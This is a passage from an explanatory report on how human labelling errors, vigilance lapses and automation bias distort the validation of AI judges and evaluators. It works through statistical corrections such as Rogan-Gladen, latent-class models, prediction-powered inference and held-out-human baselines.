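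The extra misses are hard to prevent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes an earlier project by Wolfe's group that tried several remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of images with many targets and giving feedback during the bursts. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as they would if the bursts had mainly lowered their thresholds for reporting a target.

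### Time on task

Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens "vigilance." FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes a simulation of camera surveillance in which people watched for two hours. They missed about 45% of threats when two appeared, but 25% when 25 appeared. Many of the missed threats were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife.

Results from vigilance experiments don't transfer directly to most inspection jobs. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that people in the classic experiments watched for brief signals, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A guard whose attention drifts for ten seconds may miss a threat for good, but a radiologist can look at the same X-ray again. The six radiologists in the mammogram study read for about three hours and missed only 12%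 of the cancers, but Evans and colleagues did not compare early cases with late ones.

Long hours still seem to matter. See and colleagues cite a recommendation that people inspect continuously for no more than two hours. Sanquist and Harrison (2021), in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, cite research showing that fatigue grows with time on task, particularly at night. They describe how, in 2012, analysts at the Shearon Harris nuclear plant missed a quarter-inch flaw that was present in their recorded data. The analysts were working long shifts in a cramped, noisy space. But the plant's own investigation also found that the flaw was hard to detect, so it isn't clear how much fatigue contributed.

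Records from ordinary work are no clearer. Food inspectors cite fewer violations late in the day, but tiredness may not be the reason. The evidence is good enough to justify breaks and shorter shifts, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a labeller loses per hour.

Automation may make vigilance more important. See and colleagues warn that when a machine finds the defects, an active inspector can become a passive monitor who waits for the machine to fail. Watching an AI safety monitor for rare mistakes is much closer to the task in the classic vigilance experiments than a radiologist's work is.

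### Checking someone else's verdict

Inspectors often know what an earlier inspector concluded. In November 2018, workers at the Palisades nuclear plant found a leak from a crack that had been growing for 12 years. The crack was visible in data from earlier inspections. According to Sanquist and Harrison, the inspectors had relied on previous reports that attributed the signal to the shape of the part, and they did not believe a crack could form there. One company that does such inspections now has two analysts read the same data separately and compare their conclusions only after both have finished.

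#### Teachers and wrong scores

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how well people correct a verdict they know came from a machine. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested score of 5 out of 10 and asked each teacher what mark it deserved. The suggested score was always three points off. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the score came from either a colleague or an AI system.

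The main measure was the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair mark:

| Suggested score of 5 | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.94 | 1.82 |

For harsh scores, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label after the researchers adjusted for differences such as teachers' subjects and counties. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by 14%. Teachers were therefore somewhat more willing to let a harsh score stand if they thought a machine had given it.

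For lenient scores, the AI label made no statistically significant difference, but it may still have had an effect. The data are compatible with anything from a gap 0.6 points smaller to one 0.4 points larger, a range that includes effects as large as the 0.3 points found for harsh scores.

The difference between the labels mattered less than the error teachers left uncorrected under both. The suggested score was three points off, and on average between about half and two-thirds of that error remained, even though teachers had a list showing whether each answer was right or wrong. Some of the remaining error may reflect teachers' own marking habits, since no group marked the work without a suggested score. But teachers seldom have such a list in real grading, so errors would usually be harder to spot.

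The AI label's effect on harsh scores was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or rated their technical skills highly. The differences between groups were uncertain, but they give no reason to assume that people comfortable with technology will check it more carefully.

#### Radiologists and AI predictions

The teachers stayed too close to the suggested score, whereas the radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI system's predictions too little weight.

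In the study, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability that patients had various chest conditions. They always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental setup, they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probability estimates, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Nevertheless, seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

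The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they were not ignoring it. They became more accurate when its predictions were confident and less accurate when its predictions were uncertain. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly. In simplified form, their model is:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from own reading)

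A person who reasons correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to them. The radiologists instead gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own (*b* < *d*). They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist's reading puts the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI's prediction, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by 3. If the prediction is based on something the radiologist overlooked, the correct odds are 9 to 1, or 90%. If it is based only on the same cloudy patch the radiologist saw, the correct odds are still 3 to 1.

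A radiologist who gives the AI half weight (*b* = 0.5) and ignores the overlap will multiply the odds by √3 in both cases and reach about 5 to 1, or 84%. That is too low in the first case and too high in the second. Underweighting the AI alone would only waste some of its benefit. According to Agarwal and colleagues, ignoring the overlap can make a radiologist less accurate than they would be without the AI.

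They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, either a radiologist alone or the AI alone should handle most cases, and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction should handle few. Training might change this, although participants had already seen 50 example cases with the AI's output, and about 60% had used AI tools in radiology before.

The study measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged estimates of five chest specialists, so it can't detect mistakes that the specialists shared with the AI or the participants. But the specialists did not see the AI's predictions, so those predictions could not have influenced their estimates.

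People also gave AI too little weight when checking facts. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described fact-checkers who saw an AI's estimate of whether a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone.

### Collecting labels to validate an AI evaluator

If labellers see an AI judge's verdicts before they label, their labels are not independent of the judge and can make it look better than it is. Developers may still be tempted to show the verdicts first, because correcting them is quicker than labelling every item from scratch.

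The Greek teachers' marks show how large the effect can be. The harsh score was three points too low, but teachers who thought it came from an AI gave marks averaging 1.6 points from the fair mark. If nearly all their marks were between 5 and 8, they averaged only about 1.4 points from the AI's score. A developer who used these marks as the reference standard would then conclude that the AI was off by about 1.4 points instead of 3.

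Even labellers who distrust an AI evaluator can be swayed by it. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but their estimates still moved towards its predictions without becoming more accurate on average. Showing people an AI evaluator's output can therefore raise their agreement with it without improving their labels. Developers can avoid this by having people record a verdict before they see the output, and using that verdict as the label.

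Developers often build validation sets in which about half the items are violations, because a random sample would contain very few. People labelling such a set may search more thoroughly and flag more readily than they would in ordinary work. This helps if the purpose is to produce an answer key, since the labellers will probably miss fewer violations. But their detection rate on that set may not show how well human reviewers perform when violations are rare.

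The difference can change which of two reviewers looks better. Suppose an AI system detects 80% of cancers in the mammograms used by Evans and colleagues, with about the same false alarm rate as the radiologists. It would do worse than the radiologists in the test session, who found 88%, but better than the same clinic's radiologists in their daily work, who found 70%. If the AI assesses each mammogram separately, its detection rate will not fall after a hundred healthy patients.

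Measuring people at a realistic prevalence requires a large test set. If 1% of items are violations, developers need 5,000 items to include 50 violations, compared with 100 items in a balanced set. Blind tests like the one by Evans and colleagues require few extra labels, but developers have to add the planted violations slowly enough to keep them rare.

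## What errors in the human reference do to an evaluator's score

Even carefully collected labels contain mistakes. Developers who treat them as correct will mark some of an AI evaluator's right verdicts as wrong and some of its wrong verdicts as right.

### A flawless evaluator with a poor score

Suppose an AI evaluator makes no mistakes at all. It examines 1,000 items, 100 of them defective, and a developer compares its verdicts with those of inspectors who flag 85% of defective items and 35% of acceptable ones, as See's weapons inspectors did. The inspectors flag 85 defective items and 315 acceptable ones:

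| | Inspectors flag (400) | Inspectors pass (600) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flags (100) | 85 | 15 |
| Evaluator passes (900) | 315 | 585 |

The evaluator agrees with the inspectors on 670 items, or 67%, and kappa is 0.21. If the developer treats the 400 items the inspectors flagged as the true defects, the evaluator seems to have caught only 85 of them, a detection rate of 21%. An evaluator that passed everything would agree with the inspectors on 60% of items, only seven percentage points less than this perfect evaluator.

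An evaluator that copied all the inspectors' verdicts would score 100%, although it would be wrong on 330 items. The score can also rise as an evaluator gets worse. If a flawless evaluator began to make half of the inspectors' false alarms, its true accuracy would fall from 100% to 84%, while its agreement with the inspectors would rise from 67% to 83%.

The flawless evaluator's apparent detection rate falls as defects become rarer, because false alarms make up more of the inspectors' flags:

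| Share of items that are defective | Agreement | Apparent detection rate | Apparent false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 71% | 19% |
| 10% | 67% | 21% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 65% | 2% | 0.2% |

Even much better labellers would distort an evaluator's score when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of an AI system's outputs break a rule, and labellers catch every violation but also flag 1% of the acceptable outputs. About half of their flags are then false alarms, so a flawless safety monitor scored against their labels would appear to miss about half of all violations.

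When people and the evaluator make mistakes independently, false alarms in the human labels look like misses by the evaluator, and human misses look like its false alarms. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives an example from medicine. When researchers take a physician's diagnosis as correct, diagnosis by computer seems to make more errors than it really does.

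### What an agreement rate leaves open

Suppose a person is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no items, and an AI evaluator agrees with the person on 80 of the 100. The evaluator's accuracy depends on which 20 items they disagree on. If those are the 20 the person got wrong, the evaluator is right on all 100, because rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer leaves only the right one. If the person got all 20 of those items right, the evaluator is wrong on them and also repeats the person's 20 mistakes, so it is right on only 60.

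The general rule takes a little algebra. Let *a* be the share of items the person gets right, *g* the share on which the evaluator agrees with the person, and *x* the share on which both are wrong. Both are then right on *g* − *x* of the items, and only the person is wrong on 1 − *a* − *x*. The evaluator is right in both of these cases:

evaluator's accuracy = (*g* − *x*) + (1 − *a* − *x*) = 1 + *g* − *a* − 2*x*

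A developer can measure *g* and perhaps estimate *a*, but can't see *x*. The shared errors can't exceed the person's errors (1 − *a*) or the agreements (*g*). They also can't be fewer than zero or than *g* − *a*, since the two can't both be right more often than the person is. Putting the largest and smallest possible values of *x* into the formula gives the limits:

|*a* + *g* − 1| ≤ evaluator's accuracy ≤ 1 − |*a* − *g*|

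| Person's accuracy | Agreement | Possible accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% to 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% to 100% |
| 80% | 95% | 75% to 85% |
| 67% | 67% | 34% to 100% |

The last row describes the flawless evaluator, which is at the top of its range. The second and third rows show that more agreement isn't always better. Once an evaluator agrees with a person more often than the person is right, it must be repeating some of the person's mistakes, so further agreement lowers its highest possible accuracy.

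#### Ranking evaluators in the wrong order

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when models are better than a fallible judge, the judge can rank them in exactly the wrong order. The paper considers a judge that grades yes-or-no answers from models that know everything the judge knows and more. Whenever a model is right and the judge is wrong, the judge marks the model down, so the best model gets the lowest score.

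The same thing can happen when a person's labels are the standard for AI evaluators. Suppose the person labels 80 of 100 items correctly. Evaluator A gets those 80 and 10 more right, while evaluator B gets those 80 and 15 more right. A repeats 10 of the person's mistakes, so it agrees with the person on 90 items. B repeats only 5, so it agrees on 85. A developer who chose the evaluator with the higher agreement would pick A, although B is more accurate.

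Real evaluators also make mistakes that people don't, so a complete reversal is unlikely. But the problem will grow as AI evaluators become more accurate than the people who label their test sets.

#### Re-examining only the disagreements

A developer who suspects that the labels contain errors may have someone recheck each item where the evaluator's answer differs from the human label. This can turn a score that is too low into one that is too high. In a small simulation, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions* compared an AI classifier with labels from simulated people who were right 80% of the time. The classifier's true detection rate was 77%, but it appeared to be 63% against the original labels and 80% after another simulated person rechecked the disagreements.

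Rechecking only the items on which a person and an evaluator disagree inflates the evaluator's score, because their shared mistakes still count as correct. If each is right 80% of the time and they err independently, both are right on 64% of items and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. A perfect recheck would find the evaluator right on half of the remaining 32%, which would raise its score to 84%. The four points above its true accuracy are the shared mistakes. If both were wrong on 15% of items instead of 4%, the evaluator would score 95% after the recheck, with a true accuracy of 80%.

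### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

An AI evaluator that is more accurate than human raters can agree with them more often than they agree with each other, so the raters' agreement rate is not the highest score it could reach. Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and they err independently. They agree on 82% of items, because both are right on 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1). An evaluator that is right 95% of the time, and also errs independently, would agree with each rater on 86% of items. A perfect evaluator would agree with each rater on 90%.

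If the raters tend to make the same mistakes, they can agree with each other more often than a perfect evaluator agrees with them. Two raters who are each right on 90% of items and make all the same mistakes agree 100% of the time, while a perfect evaluator agrees with each of them only 90% of the time. The two rates are equal when half of each rater's mistakes are shared, because both raters are then right on 85% of items and wrong together on 5%, which makes their agreement 90%.

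A high score doesn't prove that an evaluator is better than people, either. An evaluator that copied one of the two independent raters would agree with that rater on every item and with the other on 82%. Its average would be 91%, slightly higher than the perfect evaluator's. This is one reason to test evaluators against people whose labels weren't used to build them.

#### What human agreement does limit

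Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, show that the rate at which human raters agree limits how accurate they can be. Suppose two raters both have accuracy *c*, and each is at least as likely as usual to be right when the other is right. Both are then right on at least a fraction *c*² of the items, and they agree whenever both are right, so their agreement rate is at least *c*². This means their accuracy can't be higher than the square root of their agreement rate. Two such raters who agree on 82% of items can be at most 91% accurate.

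Their other main result sets a minimum for an AI system's accuracy. If the system is usually right on the items that the human labels get wrong (more than half of them, for yes-or-no questions), it is correct at least as often as it agrees with the labels. If its agreement with people also exceeds the square-root limit, it must be more accurate than the average rater.

The test works better with labels pooled from several raters. A perfect evaluator agrees with a single 90%-accurate rater on only 90% of items, just short of the 91% needed to pass. If three such raters err independently, their majority verdict is right 97% of the time, so a perfect evaluator agrees with it on 97% of items and passes.

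When Xu and colleagues applied the method to existing data on sentiment and on whether one sentence follows from another, several models passed. But the condition about human mistakes is doubtful for a system trained on human labels, because it may have learned the mistakes too. For example, the evaluator that copied See's inspectors agrees with them on every item, so it repeats all 330 of their mistakes.

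### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often an inspector errs, they can work backwards from the inspector's flags to the true share of defective items. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen studied this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Let *s* be the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the true share of defective items. The share of items the inspector flags, *q*, consists of detections and false alarms:

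*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

See's inspectors would flag 40% of the 1,000 items in the first example. The formula correctly gives (0.40 − 0.35) / (0.85 − 0.35) = 0.05 / 0.50, or 10%.

However, a small mistake in the assumed false alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the developer believed the rate was 30% instead of 35%, the formula would give 18%, nearly twice the true figure. Dividing by 0.50 also doubles the random error in *q*, so with 1,000 verdicts the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 16% even if the error rates were known exactly.

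In practice, developers have to estimate the inspectors' error rates as well. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive how this adds to the uncertainty. By their formula, if the developer had measured those rates on 100 defective and 100 acceptable items, the estimate of 10% would have a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points, no matter how many more items the inspectors examined.

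Developers can use the same formula when an AI judge replaces the inspector, for example to estimate how often a model breaks a rule. But the judge's error rates may vary with the model it judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this variation makes comparisons between models more fragile than estimates for a single model.

#### Correcting the evaluator's own score

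Choi and colleagues show that known human error rates can also help recover an evaluator's true detection rate. The developer applies the Rogan-Gladen formula separately to the items the evaluator flagged and the items it passed. The inspectors flagged 85 of the flawless evaluator's 100 flagged items, and (0.85 − 0.35) / 0.50 = 100%, so all 100 must be defective. They flagged 315 of the 900 items it passed, or 35%, for which the same formula gives 0%, so none of those are defective. This corrects the detection rate from the 21% measured against the inspectors' labels to 100%.

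The correction works only if the evaluator and the inspectors err independently. For the evaluator that copied the inspectors, the formula implies that 520 of its 400 flagged items are defective, which is impossible, so the developer would at least notice a problem. Weaker dependence can produce a wrong answer that looks plausible. Suppose an evaluator catches 60 of the 100 defects and raises 40 false alarms. If the inspectors had also flagged 30 of those 40 items, instead of the 14 expected by chance, the corrected detection rate would be 92% instead of 60%.

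### Estimating error rates without an answer key

When inspectors' error rates are unknown, latent-class models can sometimes estimate them from the pattern of agreements alone. These models treat the true answer as a hidden, or latent, category.

Hui and Walter used two tests on two groups of people, with the disease more common in one group than in the other. Their method requires as many observed numbers as unknowns. Each person has one of four combinations of results, and the shares of people with each combination must add up to 100%, so each group supplies three independent numbers and the two groups supply six. The six unknowns are each test's detection rate and false alarm rate, and the prevalence in each group. A single group would supply only three numbers for five unknowns.

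They tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux and the newer Tine, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second were infected, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of infections and the Tine test 3.1%. The researchers who supplied the sanatorium data had also calculated the miss rates directly, from 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by laboratory culture. They got 3.0% for Mantoux and 3.3% for Tine, close to the model's estimates.

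A developer could copy this design by having a person and an AI judge both label outputs from two models, one of which breaks the rules more often. But the method assumes that each labeler's error rates are the same for both models' outputs. This is doubtful for people, who tend to miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating the error rates of several observers, with any number of categories. The method starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority verdict on each item, and estimates each observer's error rates from that. It then improves the guess by giving more weight to observers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. With three observers and yes-or-no answers, one group of items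 is enough, because the data provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

#### How correlated errors break the method

In their basic form, both methods assume that observers err independently given the true answer. If two observers share mistakes, their extra agreement raises the model's estimates of their accuracy.

Suppose two people and a flawless AI evaluator answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Each person is right 80% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. A latent-class model that assumes independence would produce these estimates:

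| Items both people get wrong | How often the people agree | Estimated accuracy of each person (true value 80%) | Estimated accuracy of the evaluator (true value 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 68% | 80% | 100% |
| 10% | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| 20% (identical errors) | 100% | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the model's estimates imply that the people are perfect and that the evaluator is wrong whenever it disagrees with them, which is the reverse of the truth. The model fits the data exactly, so nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. If the evaluator shared mistakes with one of the people, the bias would favour the evaluator and that person at the expense of the other person.

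Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) measured the problem in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, using simulations with 500 patients and five tests. Four were similar blood tests, and the fifth, a laboratory culture, erred independently of them. When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients, a model that assumed all five tests erred independently underestimated the culture's specificity. The model's 95% intervals for that specificity contained the true value in only 8% of simulations.

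Treating the culture as a perfect reference was even worse. It made the blood tests' specificity look 10 to 20 percentage points lower than it was, and the intervals never contained the true value. Keddie and colleagues conclude that even wrongly assuming independence is much better than wrongly assuming that one test is perfect. Developers who treat human labels as the truth make the second assumption.

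Newer models can allow for shared errors, but the analyst usually has to specify which observers share them. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) reports that models specifying the correct pairs of observers did substantially better than models that assumed independence. A version that estimated the pairs from the data worked reasonably well in simple cases but often failed to converge in complicated ones. Someone validating an AI judge therefore needs outside evidence about shared errors, for example from planted defects or from knowing whose labels trained the judge.

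### How many true labels an AI judge can save

True labels cost much more than AI verdicts, so many developers want to combine a few true labels with many AI verdicts. A common method is prediction-powered inference. Suppose an AI judge accepts 80% of a model's 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 other answers with true labels, the judge accepts 78% but only 72% are correct. The judge's acceptance rate on the sample is six points too high, so the estimate of the model's accuracy is 80% − 6 points = 74%.

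This removes the judge's bias on average, however bad the judge is. But the correction comes from a small sample and has its own random error. Dorner and colleagues find that how far a judge can reduce the number of true labels needed for a given level of precision depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, developers need at least 1 − *ρ*² times as many true labels as they would without it.

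Their main theorem concerns a judge whose verdicts are correct no more often than the answers of the model it judges. In that case *ρ*² is at most one half, so no unbiased method that combines a random sample of true labels with the judge's verdicts can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

An example shows why the savings are so small. Suppose a model gets 90 of every 100 answers right, and measuring its accuracy precisely enough would take 1,000 true labels. Each of these judges agrees with the truth 90% of the time:

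| Judge's verdicts on 100 answers (10 of them wrong) | True labels still needed |
|---|---|
| Rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones | about 560 |
| Rejects 5 wrong answers and 5 right ones | about 800 |
| Accepts every answer | 1,000 |

Wrong answers are so few that a judge with a 10% error rate makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers. Each of the first two judges is mistaken in half of its rejections. The table also shows that readers can tell little about how useful a judge will be from a 90% agreement rate.

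Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on two benchmarks, one with multiple-choice questions and one in which experts compared chatbot answers. Judges giving yes-or-no verdicts reduced the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models of 2024 graded a much weaker model. Judges can reduce it further if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, since they can then be more accurate than the model they grade. The limit also applies to cheap human labels, such as those from crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they are grading.

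The problem persists with newer models. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers and corrected the results with the Rogan-Gladen formula. They then calculated whether measuring a judge's error rates would take fewer human labels than checking the answers directly. It would for only 6 of 56 pairings on a text benchmark and none of 56 on a benchmark with images.

Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers to the text questions, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often.

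#### When the "true" labels come from people

These calculations assume that the expensive labels are correct. Papers on correcting AI judges often make the same assumption about human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) assumes that people agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements, and treats the human verdict as the truth. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also treats the human label as the truth.

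Prediction-powered inference moves the estimate towards the human labels, even when those labels are biased. The flawless evaluator in the first example flags 10% of items, which is the true defect rate, while See's inspectors flag 40%. The method would treat the 30-point difference as the evaluator's bias, add it back and give a defect rate of about 40%. A larger sample would make the developer more confident in that figure without bringing it closer to 10%.

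An appendix to the paper by Choi and colleagues drops the assumption that people are always right. What developers can do then depends on what they know about the people:

- If human errors are negligible, the usual methods work.
- If developers can measure the people's error rates on cases with trustworthy answers, they can apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to the human labels first. The uncertainty in those error rates carries through to the final estimate.
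- If the error rates are unknown and each item has only one human label, the data generally can't determine the model's true accuracy. Developers need repeated labels, expert review or further assumptions.

The experiments didn't test the appendix's mathematical extension on real human mistakes, because the benchmarks had answer keys. Correcting the AI judge's error rates this way also assumes that the judge and the people err independently, and the earlier examples show that this assumption can fail badly.

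### When more than one verdict is defensible

All of these corrections assume that each item has one right answer. But a careful reader asked whether a comment is toxic may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. For such questions, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that developers should ask people for every answer they consider reasonable, which the paper calls a response set, instead of forcing them to pick one.

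Suppose ten people read the same comment. Three think only "toxic" is reasonable, four think only "not toxic" is, and three would accept either. If the form allows one answer, three to six people could choose "toxic", depending on which answer the last three pick. The majority label could therefore change even if everyone's opinion of the comment stayed the same.

An AI judge might hold the same mix of views as people but break ties differently, so its forced answers would seem to disagree with theirs. A judge with different views could also match people's forced answers by luck. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the underlying response sets can't be recovered from forced answers unless raters have instructions for what to do when several answers seem reasonable. The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and instruct people to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

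Where that isn't possible, they recommend comparing how often people and the judge include each option in their response sets. In the example, six of the ten people include "toxic" and seven include "not toxic". A judge would match them perfectly if, when asked repeatedly, it included "toxic" 60% of the time and "not toxic" 70% of the time. The error is the squared difference between the human and judge rates for each option, averaged over items.

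This leaves the decision about borderline cases to whoever uses the judge. A website for children might remove any comment that at least 20% of people could reasonably call toxic, while a political forum might remove only those that at least 70% could. The first site would remove the comment in the example and the second would keep it, whereas with a single majority label both would get the same answer.

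#### Does it change which judge looks best?

Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. They chose the best judge by various measures of agreement, then checked how well it filtered content or estimated how common a property was.

On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by agreement with forced answers. Mistral Small ranked first when the judges were measured against response sets, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. On the fluency task, choosing a judge by one of the forced-answer measures added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent texts.

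The size of these effects is uncertain because the existing datasets contained only people's forced answers. The researchers had to simulate people's response sets by assuming how often someone who gave a negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values based on how the AI judges behaved, but used the same value for every item within a task. The results show that forced answers can put judges in the wrong order, but not how often this happens with real people.

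Response sets take labellers more effort, but developers may not need them for every item. In the simulations, 100 items with both a forced answer and a response set were enough to choose judges almost as well as complete response sets did. If developers have only forced answers, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the judge with the whole spread of human answers instead of the majority label.

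## Validation studies of AI judges and graders

Many developers validate an AI judge by checking whether it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, a standard that dates from 2023.

### Where the standard came from

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested GPT-4 on pairs of chatbot answers. The questions came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups on subjects such as writing, maths and coding. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, said which of two answers was better or called it a tie. On the first question of each conversation, they agreed this often:

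| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% |

The results for follow-up questions were similar. Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 matched people's preferences as closely as people matched each other's, and proposed AI judges as a cheaper alternative to human evaluation. According to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), MT-Bench became the most widely used benchmark for testing judges.

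The comparison is fair in one respect, because the researchers compared both GPT-4 and each person with one other person at a time. But the 85% leaves out about a third of the votes, because it excludes any vote where either side called a tie. GPT-4's verdict also counted as a tie if it changed when the two answers swapped places. Agreement rose from 70% when the two chatbots were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was much better, so adding more weak chatbots would have raised the figure even with the same judge.

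GPT-4 could also match people's preferences without being accurate. In 20 trials with maths problems, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times. When Zheng and colleagues first had it solve each problem separately, then showed it that solution, that number fell to three.

When someone's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Their willingness to change is weak evidence that GPT-4 was right. GPT-4 may have noticed something they had missed, but the Greek teachers also stayed close to suggested scores that were wrong.

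### Comparing a judge with a panel

Many later studies score the judge against a pooled label, such as a majority vote, but compare people with each other. This makes the judge look better than it is. Suppose people and an AI judge each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and all err independently. Two people agree on 68% of questions. The majority verdict of three people is right on 90%, because two of them can outvote the third's mistake, so the judge agrees with that verdict on 74%. The judge appears to be six points better than people, although it is equally accurate.

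The remedy is to give people the same test. If the fourth person is scored against the majority of the other three, that person also agrees on 74% of questions. Researchers call this a held-out-human baseline. They leave out each person in turn and combine the results.

When a study measures how often a person agrees with the majority, that person's own vote should not count towards the majority. In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human votes 85% of the time, while individual people agreed with the majority 90% of the time. Each person's own vote had helped to decide the majority, so this comparison favours people.

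The comparison in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite bias, in favor of the AI judges. The researchers used AI judges to grade formulas that other models had proposed. The judges' kappas against the majority labels of five experts were between 0.77 and 0.84, and the researchers note that each kappa falls within the range for pairs of experts. The judges may well be as good as one expert, but they could be somewhat worse and still pass this test, because it is easier to agree with the majority of five experts than with a single expert.

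### Three software benchmarks

For *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, researchers applied a held-out-human baseline to three software benchmarks from earlier studies:

- 1,163 summaries of computer code. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency.
- 400 commit messages, which are notes that programmers write to describe a change to their code. Six people rated how well each message explained what had changed and why, from 0 to 4.
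- 124 pieces of code. Nine computer science students rated their readability from 1 to 5.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that allows more than two raters and penalises near misses less than large disagreements. Human agreement ranged from 0.23 for readability to 0.75 for content adequacy, averaged over two programming languages. They used the median rating as the pooled label. For each benchmark, they used the judge that the original study had reported as best: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

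| Criterion | People with each other | Judge with the median | Held-out person with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy (Java) | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Content adequacy (Python) | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Conciseness (Java) | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Conciseness (Python) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Fluency (Java) | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Fluency (Python) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| What changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
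| Why it changed | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The judge did worse than the held-out person on all nine rows, though the gap was only 0.03 on "why", and the larger gap on readability could be due to chance. Comparing the judge's agreement with the median to people's agreement with each other would make the judge appear to beat people on both.

The baseline makes the most difference on readability, where the median comes from eight other people. It makes little difference on the code summaries, because the median of two people's scores is the midpoint between them, so a mistake by either person still shifts it.

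The researchers also treated the judge as one more rater and compared it with each person separately, a check that needs no pooled label. People still agreed with each other more than with the judge on all nine rows, and only the readability difference could be due to chance.

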